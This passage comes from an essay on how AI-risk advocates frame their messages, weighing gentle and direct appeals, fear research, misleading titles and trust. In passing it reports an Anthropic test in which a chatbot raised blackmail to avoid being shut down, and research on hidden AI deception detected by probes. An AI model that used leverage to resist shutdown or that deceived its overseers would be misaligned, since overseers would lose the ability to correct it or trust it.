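Cameron and colleagues asked 705 people in four countries how much meat they would be willing to give up for a week. Among the 205 Dutch students in the sample, almost 96% would accept a 10% cut and 34% would give up meat entirely. The researchers then calculated how many meat meals each request would save if people kept their word, which they may not. The 10% cut was the most popular request but would save the least, at 0.78 meals per person, compared with 2.40 for giving up meat and 3.12 for a 70% cut. Cameron and colleagues also mention a review in which more forceful appeals did better than modest ones.

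These experiments resemble the choice between asking the legislator for a testing law and asking for a halt, since the law might provide part of the protection that a halt would. Moving from job loss to extinction is different because a person who is very worried about losing a job isn't halfway to worrying about extinction, whereas a person who eats half as much meat has done half of what a vegetarian campaigner wants. None of these studies tracked whether people who cut down on meat later gave it up, which would be the closest parallel to a funnel.

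### What AI-safety groups have measured

As of December 2026, no AI-safety group appears to have published the share of people who arrived through a video about jobs or deepfakes and later finished a course on extinction risk or acted on it. That figure would help most, but the video platforms can't supply it. In a debate over how to rate the cost-effectiveness of AI-safety videos, Martin Percy pointed out that YouTube has no data on whether viewers understood a video, changed their minds or did anything differently.

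The little available evidence is about messages that raise extinction directly. ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations had about 18 times as many views as the Siliconversations video that got people to email their representatives. But a video maker who talked to people at ControlAI and Rational Animations believes their collaboration led to many fewer emails, and thinks this is because Siliconversations devoted its whole video to getting people to write. The comparison shows that views are a poor guide to action, but because both videos were about extinction, it doesn't show whether a gentler subject would have done better.

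The same video maker has posted short clips that reached more than a million people in two weeks, and thinks that counting clicks misses most of their value because people need to meet an idea several times before they act on it. The video maker's own example is *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future, which took an interview, the full text, two videos and a good deal of clip editing to sink in. This is plausible, and it means the first video may have had a large effect on someone who acts after the fifth. But all five encounters were with the same scenario, so the example supports repeating the argument about extinction and gives no reason to start with deepfakes.

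Another creator says that many people in AI safety credit Robert Miles, whose videos explain the technical problem directly, with getting them into the field. This also favours the direct approach, but it leaves out everyone who watched the videos and never joined the field.

### A funnel with invented numbers

A popular video can bring fewer people to the end of a funnel than an unpopular one, because losses compound at each stage. The table uses invented numbers to compare a video about job loss, which links to Brinkman's half-hour course, with one about extinction, which links straight to a full course on the subject.

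| Stage | Job-loss video | Extinction video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Start the half-hour course | 20,000 (2%) | – |
| Finish the half-hour course | 6,000 (30%) | – |
| Start the full course | 300 (5%) | 1,000 (1% of views) |
| Finish the full course | 60 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Act to reduce extinction risk | 30 (50%) | 100 (50%) |

The job-loss video gets ten times as many views as the extinction video but leads less than a third as many people to act. The critical figure is the share of people who go on from the half-hour course to the full one, which is 5% and would have to reach about 17% for the two videos to tie. But if only 0.2% of viewers clicked through from the extinction video, instead of 1%, it would lead 20 people to act, fewer than the job-loss video.

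The table also overstates the extinction video's effect. People who choose to watch a film about extinction may already be interested, and some would have found the course without it. If 80 of the 100 would have found it anyway, the video would have added only 20 people. More than 20 of the 30 who came through the job-loss video might not have found the course otherwise. Researchers would need a comparison group to correct for this.

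### A study that would settle the matter

Researchers could recruit people who have shown no interest in AI safety, pay them to watch a short video and assign them at random to one of four groups:

- a video about job loss, with a link to a career course that ends with extinction
- the same video, with a link to the same course without that ending
- a video about extinction, with a link to a course on extinction
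- a video that has nothing to do with AI

The researchers would compare everyone in each group, including people who ignored the link. Looking only at people who finished a course would repeat the error that Faunalytics warns about in its café study, where counting only those who took a pledge would have made the vegetarian request look better. The researchers could separately measure how many people choose to watch each video on a real platform, and combine the two results.

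A year later, a polling company would ask the participants an open question about what worries them most about AI. The researchers would also record who had taken a full course on extinction risk and who signed a petition for an international halt when invited. They wouldn't use a petition about jobs, because people could sign it without having become worried about extinction.

Few people will act, so the study would have to be large. If 1% of one group and 1.5% of another signed, the researchers would need about 7,700 people in each group, or roughly 31,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Lens Academy could run a much cheaper test first. When people click through from a video about job loss, its website could offer a random half of them the career course and the other half an openly labelled course on extinction. If 5% of one half and 10% of the other went on to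 finish the full course, about 430 people in each half would be enough to detect the difference. This would test whether the gentle route helps people who came about their jobs, but it wouldn't show which video attracts more people.

The larger study would offer some people the career course without the ending, to test whether worry about jobs grows into worry about extinction by itself. It would offer others the version with the ending, to test whether Brinkman's bridge works. If neither group ended the year more worried about extinction than the people who watched nothing about AI, the case for using job loss to lead people to the larger worry would fail, but the regulatory plan would still stand.

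## How loosely a claim may be put to a wide audience

Most people who come across Nora's message will see only its title, a leaflet or the first ten seconds of a video. She will also be most tempted there to claim slightly more than she could defend. Suppose she starts with a sentence she trusts: "In a 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%, though some gave much higher figures and all of them were guessing." That is too long for a leaflet, and she could shorten it in several ways.

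| Change | Sentence on the leaflet |
|---|---|
| Leave out detail | "AI researchers disagree about whether AI will end in disaster for humanity, but a typical guess is one chance in twenty." |
| Leave out uncertainty | "There is a 5% chance that AI will end in disaster for humanity." |
| Pick a striking but unrepresentative detail | "An OpenAI researcher sees a 70% chance that AI kills everyone within three years unless governments regulate it or companies slow down together." |

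A reader who saw only the "one chance in twenty" version and later looked up the survey would learn more but wouldn't have to change her mind about anything. If the uncertainty were left out, the 5% would look like the known risk of a side effect from a pill, and she would be surprised to learn that nobody had measured it. A sceptic could make the same mistake by announcing a 95% chance of survival. The sentence about the OpenAI researcher keeps the condition he reportedly attached to his estimate, but most readers would wrongly take him for a typical expert.

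Nora can check a short sentence by imagining that the reader sees the long version the next day. The short one is fine if the reader would then feel better informed, but not if she would feel that Nora had fooled her.

### "Blackmail" and "murder"

Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot raised the possibility of using blackmail to stop people from shutting it down. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

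Spartz didn't make up the detail. But anyone who reads the title as a summary of the research will be mistaken about the research, for the same reason that a reader of Nora's leaflet would be mistaken about AI researchers.

Most people who see a video's title don't click on it. This weakens the defense he could offer, that a title only has to get people to click because the video can explain the rest. If one in twenty people clicked, 10 million views would mean the title appeared 200 million times, and 190 million of those times the person saw only the title. Adding "in a test" would have given those people some of the missing context, though it might have reduced clicks.

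The rise in views is also weaker evidence than it seems that the word "murder" attracted viewers. A platform can start recommending an old video for other reasons, and creators rarely tell audiences about retitled videos that flopped again. Still, Spartz told this story in Berkeley to creators learning how to cover AI risk, and some of them will probably try the same thing.

Spartz has since moved towards stories about how superhuman AI might take over, because he thinks stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Viewers know that a story is invented, so it can't mislead them the way a title can. But each added detail makes a story easier to picture and less likely to come true. If a plot has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole plot has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1980s that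 people often judge the more detailed story more probable. A storyteller can correct for this by saying that the plot is one of many and that the danger doesn't depend on it.

### Asking chatbots for the odds

In 2024 a YouTube channel released a polished 16-minute film on the dangers of AI, presented by the actor and writer Stephen Fry. Its title described a $100 billion plan with a 70% risk of killing us all, a figure that came from two chatbots, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Open Culture's *Stephen Fry Explains Why Artificial Intelligence Has a “70% Risk* (2024) recommended the film to a general readership, noting that Fry had long been known for his love of technology.

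In a LessWrong discussion of the film *The $100B plan with 70% risk of killing us all*, one critic argued that its makers had chosen prompts that would get frightening answers. In one recorded exchange, the user asked the chatbot to restate its answer in a more "creative, conversational, entertaining, blunt" way. The film also acknowledged that a newer model had given a lower risk of extinction, 40 to 50%, but added that when asked to be completely honest, blunt and realistic, this model gave humanity a 30 to 40% chance of survival. That implies a 60 to 70% risk, so the added wording had raised the estimate by about twenty points. A figure that changes this much with the phrasing of the question shouldn't be in a title. The makers could have used the median estimate from the survey of human researchers, which was 5%, though the title would have been much less dramatic.

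The critic disputed other claims too. The film suggested that the work of leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever had probably gone into the chatbots' "risk calculations", which misrepresents how a chatbot produces a number. It also cited Anthropic research as showing that deception by AI can be undetectable, but left out a later finding that simple probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, could catch the models in question. habryka found one plainly false claim, that OpenAI had broken a promise not to work with the military. He wrote that OpenAI had changed its terms of service but had never made such a promise.

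But habryka also said the film had fewer outright errors than he was used to in videos like this and got the basics reasonably right. Another user, who had only listened to the audio, called it the best introduction for laypeople they knew of. The film's makers don't appear to have answered the criticisms.

The critic also argued, with some force, that LessWrong users would have attacked a film that used the same methods to argue that AI was safe, yet nearly all the early comments on this one were favourable. The critic had also written an introduction to AI risk that avoided such methods, and admitted that it hadn't gone viral. A speaker who is careful may well lose some of her audience, though the film's title may have lost it viewers too. When someone posted the film on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, it did worse than expected from its early votes, and a long-standing user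 suspected that the title had looked too much like clickbait.

### Schneider's double ethical bind

Climate scientists faced this choice decades earlier, and people still quote one of them, the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider, as if he had recommended exaggeration. Schneider gave an interview to Discover magazine in 1989, and the economist Julian Simon later quoted him in a physics newspaper as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth". Schneider (1996) replied in the same newspaper with the full passage, which doesn't contain those words. Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world* also found that they weren't in the original article.

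In the interview, Schneider said that scientists have a duty to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But he said they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which takes public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, along with simplified, dramatic statements and little mention of doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve, and said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest. He finished, "I hope that means being both." His critics usually left out that last sentence and the phrase "double ethical bind".

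Schneider explained that he had been complaining about soundbites, which leave no time for all the caveats or all the plausible dangers. He was certainly misquoted, but the full passage still poses a difficulty because it describes honesty and effectiveness as things to balance, and someone who balances honesty against something else will sometimes be less honest.

The remedies he proposed are more useful than the famous passage. One was to find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. Nora might say, "If you smell smoke at night, it's probably toast, but you get up and look." The other was to write at every length, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wants the caveats can find them. That helps curious people, but not those who see only the soundbite, so the soundbite also has to include the most important doubt.

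Schneider also wanted scientists to say which of their probabilities were objective and which were subjective. He wanted them to separate what could happen and how likely it is from what people should do about it. Nora's 30% is subjective. Her support for a testing law depends partly on how much risk she thinks a society should accept, and the parent can judge that as well as she can.

### Plain language without loss of accuracy

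*The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* suggests that much of the supposed conflict between clarity and accuracy comes from bad editing. People who explain AI risk often shorten the text of an argument without thinking about which information the listener needs. One of the essay's examples packs several unfamiliar ideas into a sentence that makes sense only to people who already know them. Another, a poster for PauseAI, tried to explain artificial general intelligence by showing one AI making another that plays chess. The essayist's partner concluded that the term meant making chess programs. The essay's replacement explains that a narrow system does one task and a general one can do many.

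The strangest example comes from an argument that humans might fare as badly beside a smarter species as other apes have fared beside us. The original wording included an orangutan using a stick "to control juice" while humans control the orangutan, and the question of whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. The essayist would instead ask whether chimpanzees are better off because a more intelligent species exists, which is far easier to understand. But one commenter objected that we can't learn anything about AI from the comparison, because companies design AI systems, whereas apes didn't design humans. Clearer wording doesn't make a weak analogy stronger, although it may help people see what is wrong with it.

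The essay's account of how AI systems work is a good model for Nora. Engineers train a system to produce the results they want without specifying how it should do so, and they often don't know why it behaves as it does. It could therefore behave in unwanted ways, and if it were powerful, the consequences could be catastrophic. Writing "could" instead of "will" conveys the uncertainty without adding length. The essay is less careful when it opens by claiming that people have mostly developed technology by understanding the systems it depends on. People baked bread and brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. The argument doesn't depend on that claim, so Nora could leave it out.

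So limited space is only part of Schneider's bind. Nora can be brief and still admit doubt, but she may lose attention however well she edits, because "murder" attracts more people than a careful account of an experiment.

The essayist hadn't tested any of the rewritten versions and relied on instinct and conversations with friends. A drama teacher who read them guessed that only about ten of the hundred people he regularly deals with would understand them, given 20 seconds. The essayist recommends checking understanding by imagining how listeners would summarise the argument if asked. Nora could also ask a few listeners to summarise it.

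Another commenter proposed telling people that uncontrolled AI research leads to dictatorship, because everyone understands dictators and the message would have the same effect on policy as the argument about extinction. But the commenter expected the AI to depose the dictator. This doesn't simplify that argument, because someone who understood the message perfectly would still not know what the speaker feared, and might support giving the technology to a government they trust.

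### What frightening messages do

Psychologists have studied for decades whether frightening people persuades them, mostly with warnings about health. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 articles covering 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. They compared groups that saw a frightening message with groups that saw a milder one or none, and expressed the difference in attitudes, intentions and behaviour as

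d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

where M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups and s is the typical spread of scores within a group. The average effect was 0.29. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message agreed with its advice more than about 61% of the people in the comparison group did. That is a modest effect, but a consistent one, and the researchers found no type of message or audience for which fear reliably backfired.

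What Nora tells people to do matters at least as much as how much she frightens them. Messages with an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can take the recommended action or that it will work, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without one. Messages that asked people to do something once also had an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that asked for repeated effort. This suggests that fear may work better for getting people to sign a petition than for keeping them as volunteers.

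In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). The interval is wide enough that the true effect could be a useful gain or a real loss. But this result gives Nora no reason to think that a parent who is already listening will be more persuaded by "murder" than by "blackmail". The stronger word may still attract people who would otherwise have scrolled past, but these experiments didn't measure that.

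Trippenbach and colleagues used the theory that reminders of death make people defensive to explain why warnings of extinction fail. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several of the theory's predictions and found no support for them. Messages that used the word "death" had a smaller same-day effect than messages that didn't (0.16 against 0.34), but the margins of error overlapped, and the effect of the "death" messages was still positive. The theory may hold for some people and some messages, but it is a poor general reason for avoiding the subject of death.

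Researchers disagree about how essential the efficacy statement is. *Threatening communication*, an earlier analysis, included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour. Only six studies qualified, and in those a threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Tannenbaum and colleagues also counted attitudes and intentions, which are easier to shift. Later research on behaviour found no added benefit from telling people they could act, so an advocate probably gains more by showing that the action would achieve something.

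That is difficult for Nora because a smoker who is afraid of cancer can stop smoking, but the parent can't personally prevent extinction, and nobody knows how much one signature helps. Only 13 of the samples in the 2015 analysis concerned the environment or society, and their average effect of 0.24 was barely distinguishable from zero. Advocates will be tempted to exaggerate the remedy as well as the danger. The title "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You" exaggerates both, although the trick was emailing a politician. Nora could say, "One email won't stop this, but politicians notice when they get hundreds."

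### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It started a small fire on a gate and hurt nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026), he was carrying kerosene and a document that called for the killing of AI executives and listed names and addresses. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, report that the document also discussed "our impending extinction".

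The district attorney says the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home meant to kill Altman because of his work on AI. The man has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyers say he was having an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). After a hearing in July, his public defender said he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since someone in psychosis can act on a fear that other people hold calmly. If the document is his, he was afraid of extinction, but it can't show whether he would have attacked someone over another fear if he had never heard of this one.

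Others were quicker to assign blame. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, by the investor Garry Tan (2026), called the attack the predictable result of an ideology and described the suspect as a member of PauseAI. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) denies this. The suspect had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, receiving a warning for ambiguous wording in one of them, but he had never held a role or attended an event.

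Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of such groups, made a more careful case to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. She accepted that the campaigners she meant didn't advocate violence, but argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people looking for a purpose. She also pointed to an earlier scare in November 2025, when OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers reported that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI had threatened to murder people at its offices. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, adds that people who expect the end of the world tend to tolerate more risk, and that extremist movements such as the Islamic State have used this.

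Critics of the industry answered that its own leaders had talked this way for years. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* recalled Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Abrams says industry leaders have led the apocalyptic talk. Their own statements make it awkward for OpenAI to blame its opponents, but they don't refute Weiss-Blatt, because frightening words could be dangerous whoever uses them. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame the violence on the mere existence of campaign groups, and that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment.

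PauseAI argues that organised, peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without one, frightened people act alone with nobody to restrain them. This is plausible, and *You can't trust violence* gives an example of such restraint. When the Stop AI co-founder disappeared, its author, who takes extinction risk seriously, called AI companies' security teams to warn them about him. But the suspect in the April attack had already found two peaceful groups. He had asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after someone told him it would.

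One case can't settle how much the rhetoric contributed. If a warning reaches ten million people and one of them turns violent, no survey or experiment of normal size could detect the effect. Because such a rare reaction can still occur in a huge audience, the speaker has to think about very unusual listeners. If Nora believes in a 30% risk, she can't remove everything frightening from her message without hiding what she believes. But she can avoid presenting 30% as certainty or suggesting that ordinary politics has already failed, since a listener who believes both has fewer reasons to refrain from violence.

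## What differing messages do to trust

Suppose Nora repeats her conversation with the AI researcher on a podcast, and a member of the union branch hears it. He learns that the woman who spent an evening talking about automation thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone. He may decide that she was being tactful, or that she was using the branch. Nobody has followed an audience like his to see how its members react. The closest real case is the effective altruism movement, which for years introduced itself to newcomers through another subject while many of its leading members cared more about the risk from AI.

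### Mosquito nets and the far future

Effective altruism became known in the 2010s for urging people to give to charities that could show how many lives they saved, such as those that hand out anti-malaria mosquito nets. Mollie Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, argues that the movement had another agenda from the start. Its books and media appearances were about global poverty, while the people she calls the core cared mostly about AI, extinction and the far future.

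Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, watched the movement's online forums for four years without joining in. She collected more than 12,000 texts and based her paper on 4,836 of them, including 1,197 from three forums. She used web archives to recover deleted pages. She didn't interview members, because the movement coached them on how to talk to outsiders and she expected them to be more candid with one another.

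In Gleiberman's account, vague words let the two agendas share a name. Newcomers took "impartiality" to mean that a child in a distant country matters as much as a child next door, while the core mainly meant that someone born in a million years matters as much as someone alive now. A person who had accepted the first idea could move on to the second without learning a new vocabulary, which she calls a "credibility bridge".

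The movement also had a recruitment funnel, much like the one Brinkman later proposed for video makers. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the main forum and conferences, described how people enter as an "audience" and become followers, participants and contributors, until a few reach the core. It called the loss of people along the way "leakage". Early publicity drew in people who cared about poverty. Organisers later concentrated on the few who seemed likely to reach the core, and by 2021 one leader warned that they would run out of recruits unless they appealed to a wider audience again.

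Gleiberman's most damaging evidence is what effective altruists wrote to each other. In 2011 a pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income, discussed the new careers organisation that became 80,000 Hours with a high-school student. The leader thought it should "talk about lives saved with their public face" and let "hardcore members hear about x-risk". Yudkowsky, who now wants advocates to raise extinction directly, wrote in 2015 that existential risk "cannot be the public face" of effective altruism, because only sending money to Africa was immediately recognisable as good. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that year that even supporters of work on AI risk, himself included, agreed they "should be kind of quiet about it" in public.

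Members who found out reacted in very different ways. One had come for the poverty charities and taken several years to accept the rest, but "never felt duped or bait-and-switched". Jan Kulveit agreed with the core about the far future but was still uneasy, writing that the arrangement felt, with some exaggeration, like "a conspiracy or a church". His reaction is a reason to doubt that converts will forgive a gentle start once they share the larger concern.

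Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic who argued that constant talk of extinction can radicalise young people, brought this research to a wider readership. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" and says its founders planned from the start to mislead donors and recruits. She also warns that AI-safety organisations test how people of different parties, ages and education levels respond to messages about extinction, and she presents the movement's history as a reason to distrust its lobbying on AI policy.

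### Whether poverty was only bait

The quotations show that several influential people recommended keeping quiet, but not how many members agreed. Gleiberman selected them from thousands of texts, and some of the people she quotes were arguing for openness. In 2017, for example, the blogger Ozy Brennan told effective altruists to "just say what you think the best cause area or charity or career is." Gleiberman also writes that she has no doubt everyone in the movement sincerely believes they are doing good, a concession Weiss-Blatt doesn't repeat.

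The movement's spending is hard to reconcile with the claim that poverty was only bait. Open Philanthropy supplied about 60% of the movement's money in 2021. By 2022 it had given more to global health and development than to any other cause, and AI was second among its recent grants. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, told 80,000 Hours in August 2022 that the movement had helped distribute tens to hundreds of millions of bed nets and saved thousands of lives. A charitable front could have cost far less. Gleiberman herself says that some deeply involved members knew all about the focus on AI and still put present-day causes first.

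But how the money was spent resolves only part of the complaint. Donors who gave money for nets could be sure it had bought nets, but volunteers couldn't be sure their time had gone where they intended. A student who gave up her evenings to run a local group because she cared about poverty may also have been finding recruits for a cause that nobody had explained to her.

Leaders' priorities also changed. MacAskill says that when he first heard, in 2009, that existential risk might matter more than global health, he thought the idea "totally crackpot". He came round to it over several years and decided to focus on it in 2017. Gleiberman and Weiss-Blatt point instead to 2012, when he wrote that newcomers often moved from poverty to existential risk, and that if you took the arguments seriously, preventing existential catastrophe mattered far more than relieving poverty. These accounts are compatible.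 MacAskill could have found the arguments strong in 2012 and still doubted that anyone could act on them, which he says was one of his main reservations. Bed nets were doing some good, but he couldn't see what one more person in a seminar on superintelligence would achieve.

The movement had also become more open by then. One member counted at least three articles about AI or the long-term future on its main website between late 2017 and early 2021, and none about global poverty. The charge of concealment therefore fits the early years much better than the later ones. But critics still use the early posts against people who work on AI policy today.

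### What an introduction should disclose

MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (2015) became the movement's most popular introduction. It is mostly about helping the world's poorest people, with some material on global catastrophes. In the 2022 interview, he said that the book most faithful to his and his colleagues' thinking "would've been broader". He had wanted more about animals, but the publishers didn't want the book to seem too weird. He had also considered writing much more about catastrophic risks, but decided against it because he didn't want the book to lose its focus and it wasn't clear what readers could do about them.

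Those are ordinary reasons for leaving things out of a book. The critic of Ball and Piper objected mainly that MacAskill, as far as the critic knew, had made no real effort to tell readers about the omissions until the interview, although he had published dozens of other pieces in the meantime. Many readers had never heard of the missing subject and couldn't have noticed the gap themselves, but a paragraph in the preface would have told them about it.

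Authors can create the same gap without a publisher's intervention. A forum user asked MacAskill's team whether the publisher had cut anything from his next book for a general readership, *What We Owe the Future* (2022). *WWOTF* reports that a colleague knew of no cuts and said MacAskill had fitted the book to its audience himself, in "mundane and standard ways". Yet one reviewer worried that students who joined the movement because of the book would feel tricked when they found that most people in it considered AI the greatest long-term risk.

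A member of a student group in Bath, who was interested in conservation and plant biology, came back from a conference in London surprised that about half the organisations there worked on AI. The group's organiser admitted to mentioning climate change and pandemics before AI when talking to passing students. As a remedy, the organiser proposed in 2025 that the movement's standard introductory course include figures, updated every year, on how the movement divides its money. Newcomers would also discuss whether the shift towards AI came from good reasoning or from the movement's culture.

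In a 2024 survey of the movement, 47% of highly engaged members prioritized a cause concerned with the long-term future, and 13% prioritized one concerned with the present. Among less engaged members, the figures were 26% and 31%. People may change their minds as they become more involved, or those who care most about the present may drift away. The survey results don't distinguish between these explanations, but either would be relevant to a student deciding whether to join.

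The organiser's main worry was that such figures would drive away people with unusual interests, who might challenge the movement's assumptions. But the organiser argued that these people already leave, after putting in more time. A two-minute pitch is too short for a table of grants, but the first few meetings have room for one. One commenter disputed the diagnosis, writing that being neutral between causes means being willing to consider any of them, and that someone who does so carefully may end up giving most of the money to one or two. That is a fair defence of unequal funding, and also a good reason to publish the figures, since the movement has no need to be embarrassed by them.

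The history can't show how much the mixed messages reduced trust. In November 2023 a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, of a fraud involving about $10 billion, and even Weiss-Blatt attributes the fall in the movement's reputation to him. Experiments are needed to separate the effect of tailoring from that of a scandal.

### When people notice an attempt to persuade them

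Most of the relevant experiments come from marketing. Researchers use the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people know about how others try to influence them. Someone who realises halfway through a film review that the studio paid for it starts to judge the tactic as well as the film. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), which combines many such studies, reports that this knowledge usually makes people resist more and think less of what the marketer did. The results vary considerably, so noticing persuasion doesn't always put people off.

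*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers on labels such as "This program contains product placement". On average, the labels made people find the content less credible, resist it more and think less well of its source. Advocates who pay for videos, as ControlAI does, should therefore expect an honest label to reduce viewers' trust.

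But most of the people who saw no label presumably finished the experiment without learning what they had missed, so their responses are weak evidence of how people react when they discover that an advocate has misled them. Nora has to compare disclosure with concealment that might be discovered, and these studies mostly tested concealment that wasn't.

Eisend and colleagues also looked at why labels have these effects. People's opinion of a brand changed when they understood that someone was trying to persuade them. Recognising that something was an advertisement helped them remember the brand but didn't change their opinion of it. A label that only names an unfamiliar non-profit might therefore do little damage to viewers' opinion of it, because they wouldn't learn what it wanted. A label saying that the sponsor campaigns against human extinction would probably do more damage, but it would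 also give viewers much more of the information they need.

Boerman and Van Reijmersdal reviewed 21 studies in *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* and found that many people don't notice disclosures. Those who did notice recognised the attempt at persuasion, but the evidence on whether they then liked the brand less was inconclusive. A disclosure that few people notice will do little damage to an advocate's credibility, but it will also leave most of the audience uninformed.

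All of this concerns companies selling things. A viewer who learns that a campaigner is afraid of extinction may think better of her than of a shoe company, since she isn't after his money. He may also be more disappointed in her if she hid that fear, because he expected more of her than of the company.

### Scientists who take sides or admit doubt

Nora's case is closer to that of a scientist who openly supports a policy. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested how such openness affects trust. As a team member explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, they showed each of a group of American adults a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of several Facebook posts by him. In the mildest post, he reported a recent finding. In others, he described the risks of climate change,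 set out the arguments for and against various policies, or called for action in general terms. In the last two, he supported a specific policy, either limiting carbon dioxide from power plants or building more nuclear plants.

Five of the six posts did not harm the credibility of Wilson or his colleagues, according to PsyPost (2017). The sixth, which favoured nuclear power, made Wilson himself less credible. Kotcher said in The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy* that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate without losing credibility.

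The experiment was too small to rule out modest losses. With 1,235 participants, or about 206 for each post, it had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of roughly 0.28 standard deviations. It also measured only each participant's response to a single post by a stranger. The climate scientist Simon Donner, quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to treat them as "a green light" to say anything they liked.

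The nuclear post may have done worse because many people dislike nuclear power. If so, audiences judge an advocate partly by whether they agree with her, and Nora would risk more by calling for an international halt than by supporting a testing law, which most Americans already favour.

Taking sides in party politics seems to damage trust more. In another experiment, 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists rated invented academics whose social media posts showed different political leanings. They found the neutral ones most credible, and the further an academic's posts leaned in either direction, the less they believed that academic's research. In a 2021 survey described in Scientific American, most of about 900 people in the United States and Germany wanted climate scientists to be politically engaged. Both results can hold, because people can welcome a scientist who supports a climate policy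 and still distrust one who sounds like a party activist. This suggests that an advocate who tailors messages may lose more trust by adopting an audience's politics than by mentioning extinction. Geoffrey Miller may have alienated more outsiders with his remarks about immigrants and Bay Area values than with his estimate of doom.

Advocates also worry that they will lose trust if they admit how uncertain they are. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Some participants saw only a figure, on a subject such as unemployment or migration, while others saw it with a numerical range or a written statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly among those who read the written statement.

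That favours "the typical researcher says 5%, and some say far more" over "nobody really knows". But the range around an unemployment figure shows how far statisticians' measurement might be from the true value, while the spread of extinction estimates shows that experts disagree. In a 2020 review of research on uncertainty, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that disagreement among experts tended to have worse effects on audiences than a stated margin of error. Nora will probably lose more trust than the BBC did, though nobody has measured how much.

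As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether AI-risk advocates lose trust when an audience learns that they told another audience something different. Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that people notice dishonesty is therefore largely untested in this field.

### When audiences can compare messages

Social media researchers use the term "context collapse" for what happens when audiences that a speaker would normally address separately can all see the same thing. The posts that Gleiberman quotes are an example. In 2011, people on Felicifia, a small forum for utilitarians, were writing for a few like-minded readers. People stopped posting there in 2014, but the posts later reached the readers of a popular technology site. Deleting them might not have helped, since Gleiberman recovered other pages from archives, and deleting a page can look worse than leaving it up.

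The audiences don't need to overlap much for people to notice that the messages differ. If 10,000 workers watch Nora's video about automation and only 1% of them ever come across her podcast about extinction, that is still a hundred people, any of whom can post the two clips side by side for the others to see. A legislator's assistant can also search for Nora's name before a meeting, or ask a chatbot to collect everything she has said in public about AI. Nora can't control the order in which people hear her messages either. The parent might find the podcast first and spend the talk on phone settings wondering why she doesn't mention extinction.

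Nora could use plainer words and different examples with the union branch than on the podcast without losing the trust of a member who heard both. But if she told the branch that "some experts are worried" and told the podcast that she puts the risk at 30%, the member will see her statement to the branch differently. He will probably also start to question her other claims, including the accurate ones about automation.

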